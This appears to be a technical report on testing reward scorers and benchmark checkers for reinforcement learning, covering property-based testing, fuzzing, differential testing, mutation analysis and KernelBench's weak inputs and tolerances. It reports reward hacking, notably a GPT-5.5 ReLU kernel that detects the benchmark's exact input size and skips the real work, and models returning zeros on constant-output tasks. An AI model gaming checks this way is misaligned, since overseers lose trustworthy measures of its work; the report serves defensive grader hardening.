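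A training experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the scorer. One copy earned its reward on the original tasks and the other on the renamed tasks, with a maximum reward of 10. They measured both kinds of reward throughout each run. In the first run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The reward on the original tasks then kept climbing while the reward on the renamed tasks levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of task.

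### Properties for reinforcement learning programs

In 2023, Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues published what they believed was the first property-based test suite for reinforcement learning. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, reprints and summarizes it. The suite covers the simulated world, its reward function and the learning algorithm.

Some of the problem tests apply to any task. They check that every state of the world translates into a state the algorithm can recognize, that no episode starts in a finished state, and that episodes end within a time limit. Another test runs several learning updates and checks that no estimated reward has become NaN or infinite.

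Other tests are specific to one problem. In one example, a car learns to brake before it hits an obstacle. The tests require that the car's position is never negative and that braking never moves a stopped car or sends a moving car backwards. The team's first model of the car's physics violated all three of these basic properties. Another test checks that, of two cars at the same speed, the one farther from the obstacle earns more reward.

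The algorithms in the suite keep a table that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. The tests check that the table starts at zero and that the algorithm picks random actions as often as it should. To check the updates, the team formally defined each one and wrote a small program to carry it out, then compared that program's results with the real code's. Hughes warns about this kind of second implementation, but here one short program covers many algorithms.

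The team planted faults in eight example problems, and in six of them the full set of tests caught at least 90 percent of the faults. The general tests alone caught almost half of all faults. But they would miss most exploits of a reward function, because the only general test that concerns rewards checks for overflow, so the programmer has to supply properties like the one about the car's distance.

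In *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) test the learning program by generating random reward functions, each favouring certain actions. They label the program as buggy if the agent's behaviour does not increasingly follow these reward functions. The test can reveal a faulty learning program, but an agent that perfectly exploits a faulty reward would pass it.

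### When a property is too weak or too strict

A scorer that gives every answer 0 satisfies six of the seven properties in the table, failing only the requirement that the reference solution gets full marks. To measure how much weak properties miss, Hughes planted eight bugs in code for storing data in trees. Properties that checked only whether each result was a valid tree, much like checking that a score is in range, missed five of the bugs, while those that related results to inputs, or to each other, collectively found all eight.

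Renaming the trains would not catch every rule that merely lists the examples. A model could describe each eastbound train by its complete set of colours and shapes, instead of by name, and join the descriptions with "or". Limiting the length of the rule would help.

A property can also become too weak when someone repairs it. Hughes first wrote that the order of two insertions into a tree does not matter, and the testing tool immediately found an exception: inserting the same key twice with different values. Skipping the test when the keys are equal removed the exception, but the property then found only one of the three insertion bugs. When Hughes instead stated what should happen with equal keys, the property found all three. A tester who adds "assume the answer is not empty" to make a failing test pass makes the same mistake, and excludes the degenerate inputs that stress testing is meant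 to cover.

A property can also be too strict and rule out a legitimate score. If a scan shows no tumour, the reference is empty. The null-answer property then requires an empty answer to score 0, while the reference property requires it to score 1. The null-answer property should therefore apply only to tasks whose reference is not empty. This exception is safe because it depends on the reference, which the optimizer does not control.

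The rescaling property suits measurements but not counts. One of the checkers in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one if the reference was at least 10,000, and none if the reference was smaller. The overall rate of 16.0 percent did not reveal this threshold. The numerical comparison fails on large whole numbers because it satisfies the rescaling property, which makes the allowed error grow with the reference.

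People sometimes disagree about what a scorer should accept, such as whether an answer may include units or be wrapped in a LaTeX box. Xin kept such cases separate and did not count rejecting them as a defect. The published code lists which forms each checker should handle, so others can dispute the choices.

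## Generating test inputs by fuzzing and property-based testing

Once a tester has stated the properties that a score must have, a program can search for inputs that violate them. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool for this in Haskell. The tool is about 300 lines of code, tests each property on 100 random inputs, and prints the first input that violates it. Hypothesis, a widely used tool for Python, also runs 100 tests per property by default.

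### Generators

A generator is a small program that produces random values of one kind, such as numbers. Testers combine simple generators into more complicated ones, for lists, trees or whole model outputs. A combined generator may never finish. Claessen and Hughes describe one for trees that chooses a branch twice as often as a leaf. It has only a 50 percent chance of finishing, because every branch needs two more trees. QuickCheck therefore gives generators a size limit, which starts small and grows as testing continues.

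Random inputs can also test much less than they seem to. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck to test the property that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones. A list with one number or none is always ordered, but a random list of five different numbers has only a 1 in 120 chance of being ordered. As a result, 81 of the 100 successful tests in one run inserted a number into a list with at most one element.

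They found a worse case in a program that makes two formulas match by filling in their variables. Every property passed, but in over 95 percent of the relevant tests, one formula was just a variable, which matches almost anything. They fixed this by generating one formula and replacing random parts of it with variables in two different ways. The two results usually match without being trivial, which cut the share of trivial tests to between 20 and 25 percent.

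The same approach works for scorers. Random text almost never contains an answer in the required format, so a scorer would reject nearly all of it before reaching the comparison step. A generator that starts with a correct output and deletes, repeats or replaces parts of it produces many more inputs that reach that step.

### Testing the toy scorer

This test uses Hypothesis to generate outputs for the toy task, giving each of the three items no answer, the correct answer or an arbitrary floating-point number.

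```python
T = (10.0, 20.0, 40.0)
outputs = st.tuples(*[st.none() | st.just(x) | st.floats() for x in T])

@given(outputs)
def test_pass_means_complete_and_close(output):
    kept = [(x, y) for x, y in zip(output, T) if x is not None]
    p = np.array([x for x, y in kept])
    t = np.array([y for x, y in kept])
    if reward(p, t) == 1:
        assert len(kept) == 3
        assert all(abs(x - y) <= 0.16 * y for x, y in kept)
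```

The property requires a passing output to answer all three items and get each roughly right. If the average error over three items is at most 5 percent, no single error can exceed 15 percent. The test allows 16 percent to leave room for rounding.

The test finds one flaw at a time as the programmer repairs the scorer:

| Version of the scorer | Minimal counterexample | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
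| Original | `(None, None, None)` | The sum over no items is zero |
| Rejects blank outputs | `(None, None, 40.0)` | The average leaves out skipped items |
| Requires three answers | `(10.0, 20.0, nan)` | NaN is not greater than 0.05 |

The position of the 40.0 or the NaN may vary. If the scorer also requires every answer to be finite, the property holds.

How quickly the test finds the second counterexample depends on the generator. If Hypothesis picks evenly among the three options, 6 of the 27 combinations are partial outputs whose answers are all correct, so the test finds one almost immediately. A generator that picked evenly among all 64-bit floating-point patterns would produce a number between 9.5 and 10.5 only about once in 33,000 tries.

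The first failing example a tool finds is usually messier than those in the table, such as (−6.1 × 10¹⁸, NaN, 3.7). Shrinking replaces one part at a time with something simpler and keeps the change if the test still fails. Here the first and last numbers can become 10 and 40. Replacing the NaN with 0 makes the scorer reject the output, so the test passes and the tool puts the NaN back. The programmer can see from the result, (10, NaN, 40), that the NaN causes the failure.

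Claessen and Hughes report that Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, added shrinking to the tool after finding some of its counterexamples too large to understand. Hypothesis shrinks integers towards zero and prefers finite numbers to infinity, and infinity to NaN. It also reruns the smallest failing test once to check that the failure repeats. This rerun can cause trouble if the scorer is a language-model judge, because the judge may change its verdict between runs. Testers can save the judge's verdicts and reuse them, or test how often it accepts an output instead of requiring the same verdict every time.

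### Bias towards boundary values

Flaws often occur at the ends of a range, so generators choose those values more often than uniform sampling would. When Hypothesis generates an integer between two limits more than 127 apart, it gives each limit an extra probability of 2/128 and each of their neighbours an extra 1/128. If a scorer fails only on 0 and the range is 0 to 1,000,000, 100 independent tests have about a 79 percent chance of finding the flaw, compared with 0.01 percent if the integers were evenly distributed.

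By default, Hypothesis can generate floating-point values such as NaN, infinity and subnormals (numbers so close to zero that the format stores them with reduced precision). The developers later made subnormals more frequent, according to a copy of the change log on PyUp. But setting either a minimum or a maximum excludes NaN, and setting both also excludes infinity. A tester who writes `st.floats(0, 100)` because valid answers lie in that range would never find the toy scorer's NaN flaw.

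Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, measured how the choice of inputs affects bug detection in graphics-processor kernels, using 16 correct kernels and 10 with planted bugs. Kernels often process data in fixed-size blocks and must ignore the unused end of the last block. Two softmax kernels failed to do this. Inputs with 128, 256 or 512 numbers never revealed the bug, while inputs with 1, 3 or 7 revealed it in 100 percent of runs for one kernel and 62 percent for the other. Across all ten faulty kernels, the small sizes revealed the bug in 78 percent of runs and the large sizes in 64 percent, and neither caused a false alarm.

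Small inputs were not always better. They exposed a faulty attention kernel in two of eight runs, while a mixture of small and ordinary sizes exposed it in four of eight. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to include ordinary sizes too.

### How likely random tests are to find a flaw

If a flaw affects a fraction p of the inputs that a generator produces, n independent tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

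| Fraction affected, p | 100 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

It takes about 3 million random tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding a flaw that occurs in one input per million. That many tests may be practical for a scorer that only does arithmetic, but not for one that calls a language model each time.

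The same formula gives an upper bound on p when every test passes. If p were 3/n, the chance of n passes in a row would be about e⁻³, or 5 percent. After 10,000 tests with no failures, a tester can therefore be about 95 percent confident that p is below 0.0003.

But p is the fraction of the tester's generated inputs that trigger a flaw, and an optimizer produces outputs with a different distribution. If the generator never produces a blank answer, 10,000 passes don't test how the code handles blank answers. Even if the two distributions match at first, a training run that scored a million outputs would give the optimizer about 300 chances to learn a flaw with p = 0.0003.

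Claessen and Hughes defend random testing with research from the 1980s and later that compared it with partition testing, which divides the inputs into categories and tests each one. They quote a survey's conclusion that running 20 percent more random tests cancels any advantage of partition testing. This is reasonable for flaws that affect a sizeable share of inputs. But for a flaw that affects one input in a million, going from 10,000 to 12,000 tests raises the chance of finding it only from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. If the flaw involves a NaN, a single hand-written test finds it. Random testing should therefore supplement the hand checks in the earlier sections.

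### Using the program to guide the search

A coverage-guided fuzzer records which branches of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further. This lets the fuzzer use passing tests to choose later inputs, which a random tester doesn't do.

Suppose a parser reads a response one character at a time and continues only if the response starts with the seven characters `\boxed{`. Random bytes would pass this check about once in 7 × 10¹⁶ tries. Each correct character leads to a new branch, which a coverage-guided fuzzer can detect, so it can find the characters one by one. If it always changes the next character, this takes about 256 tries per character, or 1,800 in total.

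Coverage does not help with the toy scorer. One right answer and one wrong answer together reach both of its branches, so a NaN reaches no new code that would make the fuzzer keep it. Numerical code generally has this problem, since the same line can work for one number and fail for another.

A fuzzer can look for numerical failures by following gradients. It picks a risky operation, such as a division, and calculates how the value going into it changes with the program's input. Suppose a scorer divides by (x − 3)² and the search starts at x = 10. The denominator is 49 and its slope is 14, so the search lowers x by 49/14 = 3.5. That halves the distance to 3, and each further step halves it again. After 30 steps, x is within 7 × 10⁻⁹ of 3. A random number between 0 and 20 would be that close about 7 times in 10 billion.

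GRIST is an early tool of this kind for machine-learning programs. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) compared GRIST with newer and more general tools on 79 programs with known numerical bugs and 15 programs from GitHub. Each tool had 30 minutes per program.

| Tool | Guidance | Known bugs found, of 79 | GitHub programs with a bug found, of 15 |
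|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | None | 23 | 3 |
| Atheris | Coverage | 25 | 3 |
| GRIST | Gradients | 78 | 3 |
| RANUM | Gradients from random starting points | 79 | 3 |
| Soft Assertion Fuzzer | Gradients and learned directions | 79 | 13 |

The last tool is Sharmin and colleagues' own. For each of 25 risky operations, they trained a small model to predict whether the operation's inputs should rise or fall to cause a failure. The tool then uses gradients to turn that prediction into a change to the program's input. GRIST and RANUM rely on hand-written failure conditions, which cover only a few operations. This limited coverage probably explains most of the difference on the GitHub programs.

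Random testing can do better than these results suggest. The RANUM paper, *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023), ran each tool ten times on each of the 79 bugs. GRIST failed in 24 of the 790 runs, and a version of RANUM that drew random inputs without following gradients failed in only 30. Hypothesis may therefore have done poorly more because of the inputs it generated than because it lacked gradients. GRIST started from the program's existing input and stayed close to it, while RANUM started from random points across a much larger space.

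Gradient search needs differentiable code, and the tools in the table that use it handle programs written with PyTorch or TensorFlow. Scorers that extract an answer from text or count passed tests have no useful gradient. Neither does a pass-or-fail score, because almost every small change to the input leaves the score unchanged. A tester can sometimes search on an intermediate value instead, such as `err` in the toy scorer.

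### Comparing two programs

Differential testing gives the same inputs to two programs that should agree and looks for cases where their outputs differ. Claessen and Hughes used it on two programs that check whether a set of logical statements is contradictory. It found three bugs, all caused by unstated assumptions about the input. Both programs required that no statement contain the same term twice, and one also required that no statement be empty.

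Sharmin and colleagues found a numerical error this way in cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The formula divides by the length of each vector, and PyTorch replaces any length below 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero. For one pair of inputs, PyTorch returned 0.840, while a more stable version in NumPy gave the correct 0.910. A check for NaN and infinity would have missed this error because 0.840 is a valid similarity value.

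In June 2026, Ray applied differential testing to scorers for short arithmetic problems, JSON tool calls and small Python functions. Ray wrote a buggy scorer and a strict one for each kind of task, and a fuzzer that produces outputs by category, such as a tool call with the wrong name or a program that prints the expected text instead of returning it. Both scorers grade every output. An output that the buggy scorer accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit, and it may indicate which check is missing.

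Over ten runs with different random samples, the buggy scorers accepted an average of 83 percent of wrong math answers, 87 percent of wrong tool calls and 56 percent of wrong programs, while the strict scorers accepted none.

Ray then added the missing checks one at a time and counted the wrong outputs that still passed:

| Scorer | Before | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 120 wrong outputs | 100 | Final-answer marker: 28; no contradictory answers: 28; tight tolerance: 0 |
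| Tool calls, 500 wrong outputs | 437 | Tool name: 374; argument values: 187; no extra fields: 124; no duplicate fields: 62; nothing but the JSON object: 0 |
| Code, 100 wrong outputs | 55 | Return values instead of printed text: 26; hidden tests: 0 |

A programmer can use a list like this to see which repairs matter most, but the counts depend on the order in which the repairs were added. The check for contradictory answers removed nothing, perhaps because the marker requirement had already caught the outputs it would have rejected. It might have looked valuable if it had been added first. The code scorer also got a check on function names and a time limit, but there was nothing left for either to remove.

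The study also ran 100 of the mathematics outputs, 60 of them wrong, through math-verify, the library from the previous section. Math-verify accepted all 40 correct outputs and 10 of the wrong ones. In those ten, the reference value appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with the study's stricter rule, so it is not clearly a bug in the library. But a model trained with math-verify could earn rewards for mentioning a likely value in passing, so the developer needs to decide whether that should count. A stricter scorer built on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, accepted the same 40 correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, while math-verify could parse 90.

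Next, Ray tested how quickly a search using only the reward finds these flaws. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics and 98 of 100 on tool calls, and within four queries in every trial. It never found one against the strict scorers. The search chose from a fixed pool of templates, so these results reflect the contents of the pool more than the search itself. If three quarters of a pool are exploits, two random picks include at least one 94 percent of the time.

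The last experiment used a very small form of reinforcement learning called a tabular policy gradient. It keeps one adjustable number per template, which determines how often it picks that template, and raises the number when the template earns a reward. These are the averages in the final round, with correctness judged by the strict scorer:

| Task | Scorer used for training | Reward | Correct |
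|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Buggy | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | Strict | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Tool calls | Buggy | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Tool calls | Strict | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Training against the buggy scorers therefore produced nearly perfect rewards for mostly wrong outputs. A separate test involved no training and used 20 programs in the style of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The buggy scorer accepted all 16 wrong programs, while the strict scorer rejected them and accepted the 4 correct ones.

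The study shows that the method works on known kinds of mistake, but it does not estimate how common they are. Ray planted the bugs and wrote both the templates that trigger them and the strict scorers that catch them, so the strict scorers' perfect results are partly due to the setup. The study also treats the strict scorers' verdicts as correct, so it would miss a wrong output that both scorers accept. The training did not use a neural network. A language model can write outputs that no template covers, and it may rarely produce the ones in the templates. Zhang's experiment with leaky tests showed that a model doesn't always learn to exploit the false positives it meets.

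### Tests written by AI agents

Writing properties and generators takes skill and time, but AI agents can now do much of the work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties, writes Hypothesis tests, investigates the failures and reports those it classifies as real bugs. When run on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages, it wrote 984 bug reports.

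Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports and judged that 56 percent were valid bugs and 32 percent were both valid and worth reporting to the package's maintainers. Claude also graded every report, and 18 of the 21 it gave full marks were valid.

One of the valid bugs was in NumPy's function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive values. The agent tested that property with large parameters and got negative numbers. The cause was catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. For example, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 for (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶. NumPy's developers accepted a fix. The same kind of error in a scorer could produce a negative distance, which would rank above a perfect match.

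Another bug was in a function that computes a hash, a short code meant to differ between different inputs. A sorting mistake made it return the same hash for every list. A scorer that compared lists by this hash would accept any list as correct.

The agent's tests can have bugs too. The agent reported that a date library sometimes puts Easter on a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. The test in that report always passes, so it could not have found the problem. It catches and ignores every error, including the one Python raises when a check fails. People should therefore confirm that an agent's test can fail by planting a violation of the property it checks.

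Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $5.56 per report and, with 56 percent of sampled reports valid, $9.93 per valid bug. The overall rate is probably lower, because the sample left out the fifth of reports that Claude had graded lowest. If none of those were valid, the rate would be 45 percent and each valid bug would cost about $12.40. These costs exclude human time. Reading all 984 reports at 15 minutes each would take 246 hours, while the agents ran for 137 hours. One quick reading may not be enough, because the reviewers often disagreed before discussing their verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.31.

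*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bugs such agents find. Its 365 bugs were planted in 40 Python libraries and chosen because ordinary random inputs rarely trigger them. When told to use Hypothesis and cover the documented behaviour, agents based on nine models found between 42 and 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81 percent with these instructions, but 39 percent when asked only to write a test that fails. In the second case, it usually stopped after exposing one bug. Different models missed different bugs, so running several finds more.

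In a sample of the failures, 31 percent occurred because the agent had used Hypothesis's `assume()` function to discard the inputs that trigger the bug. Another 31 percent occurred because the generator's range was too narrow. Hypothesis replaces discarded inputs with new ones, so a test can still complete its 100 runs without trying any input that triggers the bug.

### Which inputs count as valid

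Discarding inputs is often right when testing an ordinary library. If a function's documentation says that a list must not be empty, callers are responsible for following it. Maaz and colleagues' prompt therefore tells the agent to treat extreme inputs that break such assumptions as false alarms, and recommends generating numbers without NaN or infinity. Scorers need different advice because an optimizer may submit outputs that aren't sensible.

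Testers can restrict the generated tasks and reference answers to those that occur in practice. For example, if no task has a target of zero, the generator need not produce one. But the generator should be able to produce any output that the system being scored could submit, including blanks, NaNs and text that does not parse.

Checking whether a generated task is valid can be difficult. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, fuzzed a driving agent with simulated situations described by 66 numbers, such as the weather and the positions of other cars. Some situations may be impossible for any driver, so the researchers counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent completed the same drive. This rule excludes crashes in impossible situations, but it also excludes real failures that both agents share.

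False alarms can also come from the test's own checks. Sarkar's generator of extreme values flagged 99 percent of runs on faulty kernels but also 94 percent of runs on correct ones, because the checker treated every NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference produced the same NaN. Sarkar recommends testing every kernel automatically with the small input sizes, which caused no false alarms. The extreme values would be used only on kernels that had failed that test or were already under review, at least until the checker accepts matching NaNs.

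## Measuring which faults the tests can detect

A scorer that passes thousands of generated tests may have no faults, or it may have faults the tests can't detect. Mutation analysis helps distinguish these cases. The tester plants small faults in a program, one at a time, and counts how many the tests detect. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. *MIST-RL* (2026), a paper on generating tests, points out that this measures more than coverage, which shows only that a test ran a line of code, not that it would detect a mistake there.

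The method can measure the tests that the scorer has passed, by planting faults in the scorer's own code and checking which ones the tests detect. It can also measure the scorer itself if the faults are planted in correct submissions, since the scorer should reject every faulty one. Part of Xin's audit of mathematics checkers took this second approach, altering correct answers in ways such as adding 1.

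### Planting faults in the toy scorer

This version of the toy scorer repairs all three of its flaws:

```python
def reward(p, t):
    if len(p) != 3 or not np.isfinite(p).all():
        return 0
    err = np.sum(np.abs(p - t) / np.abs(t)) / 3
    return 1 if err <= 0.05 else 0
```

Suppose its tests are the five outputs from the first section, of which only 10.2, 19, 41 should pass, and the Hypothesis property from the previous section. Five planted faults give these results:

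| Planted fault | Five hand checks | Property test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the length check | Detect it | Detects it |
| Remove `np.abs` around `p - t` | Miss it | Detects it |
| Always return 0 | Detect it | Misses it |
| Raise the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 | Miss it | Probably misses it |
| Remove the finiteness check | Miss it | Misses it |

Each miss points to a missing test. Without `np.abs`, answers that are too low have negative errors, so 0, 0, 0 earns full marks. The hand checks miss this because none of them uses a complete set of numbers that are far too low. The property test accepts a scorer that always returns 0 because the property only restricts outputs that pass. Submitting 10, 20, 46.6, which has an average error of 0.055, would expose the raised limit.

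No test can detect the last fault, the missing finiteness check. A NaN or infinite answer makes `err` NaN or infinite, and `err <= 0.05` rejects both, so the scorer behaves the same without the check. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is called an equivalent mutant. Together, the tests detect three of the five planted faults, or three of the four detectable ones.

Tools such as mutmut and cosmic-ray automatically introduce faults into Python code. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, recommends running these tools on code that a model has submitted, because any faulty version that still passes the benchmark's grader shows behaviour that the grader does not check.

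A mutation score should also be reported with the share of tests that pass on the correct program, because a test that fails every program kills every mutant. Similarly, a scorer that rejects everything detects every planted fault. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which measures how well AI agents write tests, discards tests that fail on the correct program before computing the mutation score, and reports the share of valid tests separately.

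### Which faults should count

Equivalent mutants lower the score of every set of tests without indicating any weakness in the tests. No program can identify all of them, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is impossible in general. *CodeAssay* (2026), a coding benchmark with 185 tasks, reports that its graders detected 3,311 of 4,008 planted faults, or 82.6 percent. The graders missed at least one fault in 154 tasks, but some of the missed faults may be equivalent mutants, in which case the score understates the share of real faults the graders detect.

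A stricter approach is to count a fault only after finding a witness, a valid input that exposes it. *EduPluginBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written educational software, similarly counts a planted fault only after a separate check has confirmed it. Requiring a witness ensures that every counted fault the tests miss is real, but it excludes real faults for which nobody has found a witness yet.

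### How many faults KernelBench misses

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, used witnesses to measure KernelBench's scorer, which tests each kernel on five random inputs.

Planting faults requires source code, but KernelBench's references rely on closed-source libraries. The team therefore had a language model write a kernel for each of 188 tasks and kept only kernels that matched the reference on every set of test inputs. They then used about 120 fixed rules to plant faults in these kernels, making one small change at a time, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a bounds check.

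This produced 10,303 faulty kernels. Of these, 1,594 did not compile and 456 were duplicates or equivalent to the original, which left 8,253. The team found witnesses for 7,384 and set the other 869 aside. Compiling a kernel the usual way took about 200 seconds, or 24 days for all 10,303. A faster compiler took 84 milliseconds per kernel, or about 14 minutes in total.

KernelBench's own check missed 1,248 of the 7,384 faults, or 16.9 percent. The rate varied greatly by type:

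| Type of fault | Example | Faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus becomes minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Two axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Maximum becomes minimum | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last partial block skipped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization | Barrier between threads removed | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Result stored with fewer digits | 271 | 78.6% |

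Random numbers reveal most arithmetic faults because these faults make the result wrong on nearly any input. Tests often miss boundary faults because the official array sizes leave no partial block at the end. Tests can also miss the absence of a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait until all have written their intermediate results. Without it, a thread may read a value too early, but this usually doesn't happen on small, regular workloads.

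Precision faults go undetected because the errors they cause fall within the check's tolerance. The most common one stores each result in a 16-bit format, which changes ordinary values by at most about 0.05 percent. Du and colleagues' version of the check allows a difference of at least 1 percent, and it missed this fault in 169 of 183 cases. The fault matters when, for example, a result exceeds 65,504, the largest number the format can hold.

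The check missed about 10 percent of the faults in the median task but 40 to 73 percent in the worst tasks, most of which involve either summing many numbers or an operation called transposed convolution.

The effect of a fault can fade inside a whole neural network before it reaches the output. Across 48 networks, the check missed at least 17.3 percent of the faults with a witness. Including faults without a witness, it missed 90 percent in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, and 11 percent in ResNet-18, which repeatedly rescales its intermediate values.

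### Why more random inputs do not help

KernelBench draws many of its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest unchanged. If every number that reaches it is positive, deleting it doesn't change the output. In the formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability p that an input exposes the missing ReLU is then zero, so running more of these tests doesn't help.

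*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that exploits this gap. The kernel checks whether its input has the benchmark's exact dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216. If so, it returns the input unchanged, and otherwise it runs a genuine ReLU. KernelBench accepted it and reported a speedup of 374×, although it is wrong by up to 1.0 on negative inputs. The prompt had shown the model the code that generates the test inputs, and the genuine fallback suggests that the shortcut was deliberate. Because of the fallback, the kernel would also have passed a test with different array sizes, so catching it requires different values at the original size.

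Zhu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that in some tasks, even the correct output barely depends on the input. One of their examples, relu(x − 2) from earlier, only needs a wider range of inputs. Better inputs cannot fix their other example, the mean of a softmax. A softmax over n numbers adds up to 1, so its mean is always 1/n, and a kernel that returns this constant is correct.

Zhang and colleagues searched for more tasks of this kind by running every reference with three random seeds on four kinds of input and looking for outputs that never changed. They found three tasks whose correct answer is always zero. One reduces each row to a single number and then subtracts its mean, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on all three and got speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks.

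Zhu and colleagues also measured how much KernelBench's weak inputs inflate results. They asked a language model to find possible flaws in a sample of kernels and write a test for each, checked the tests by hand, and ran them on a large published collection of kernels. The share of correct kernels was about 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench had indicated.

Nobody planted those faults. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) gives an example of how a natural fault can go undetected. One task adds up columns of numbers and applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns large negative numbers into almost zero. A loop in an AI-written kernel stopped one step too early, so the kernel added up only half of each column. On KernelBench's inputs, the full and half sums are both so negative that GELU turns both into almost zero. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs,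 the largest difference between the correct and faulty outputs was 0.0005.

Their tool, Dirigo, finds such faults without sampling. It picks one position in the output, expresses the value each program computes there as a formula, and uses a solver to check whether any input makes the two values differ. Of 6,988 AI-written kernels that KernelBench had accepted, Dirigo found 600 (8.6 percent) to be wrong and proved 1,646 correct at every position. More may be wrong, because the other 4,742 remain unproved and Dirigo ignores precision faults by assuming exact arithmetic. The 8.6 percent is a share of accepted kernels, so it is not comparable with Du and colleagues' 16.9 percent, which is the share of faulty kernels that KernelBench accepts.

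### Outputs too small and inputs too harsh

A fault can also pass because it changes the output by less than the tolerance. Du and colleagues show that larger relative errors pass as a softmax covers more numbers, because the outputs shrink while the absolute tolerance stays at 0.01. With 64 numbers, the largest relative error that passes is 39 percent. With 393,216 numbers it is about 250,000 percent, which is why the table of zeros in an earlier section passed. Zeros have a relative error of 100 percent, so they start to pass at roughly 160 numbers. The logarithm of a softmax has much larger outputs, and only 9 of its faults fell within the tolerance, compared with 28 for the softmax.

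Rounding differences between correct kernels grow with the size of the numbers, so harsher inputs, such as much larger numbers, are not an easy remedy. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 numbers of about a million each. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single addition at that size can be off by 0.03. If half the numbers are negative and the total comes to 1, the tolerance allows an error of only 0.02, so a correct kernel can fail. If all the numbers are positive, the total is about 4 billion and the tolerance allows an error of 40 million.

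Test inputs therefore have a maximum size, above which the test rejects correct programs. Du and colleagues measured this limit for a sum of 4,096 terms. Multiplying mixed-sign inputs by 300 pushed a correct kernel's error past the tolerance, while the kernel still passed on far larger inputs that all had the same sign. To avoid false rejections, they use an input only if the known-correct kernel passes on it.

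Two of KernelBench's tasks are above the ceiling even with their official inputs. On one, the reference's 32-bit and 64-bit outputs differ by up to 0.74, and the difference exceeds the tolerance at 9,379 positions. The scorer could reject the reference itself, so a verdict on that task means little. KernelBench-Verified kept both tasks because it removes a task's inputs only if the reference returns NaN, infinity or an error.

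Another way to handle the ceiling is to set the tolerance separately for each input. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) runs the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and sets the tolerance to four times the 99th-percentile difference between the two, with a small minimum. If the relative tolerance would then exceed 0.001, the audit gives no verdict. Six existing scorers each rejected between 9 and 21 (5.2 to 12.2 percent) of the 172 kernels that passed this audit and checks on library use and timing, so false negatives are common even before the tests are made harsher.

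### Comparing the remedies

KernelBench-Verified tests each kernel on four versions of the usual inputs (unchanged, tripled, divided by 100 and negated) with a tolerance of 0.001. Du and colleagues measured the effect of both changes on a combined pool of 8,215 faults, including some from whole networks. The new inputs raised the share of faults detected by 4.0 percentage points over KernelBench's own check, and the tolerance added 4.5 points.

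The second gain depends on the starting point. Du and colleagues start from a tolerance of 0.01, but Zhang and colleagues give KernelBench's default for 32-bit numbers as 0.0001, which by their account they loosened. They argue that correct kernels can differ from the reference by about 0.0006. At 0.0001, GPT-5.5's success rate on the simplest tasks fell from 99 to 83 percent, while its average speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25× because the rejected kernels were mostly slow ones that add up many numbers. The two teams may have used different versions of KernelBench. With a default of 0.0001, the check would catch many more precision faults.

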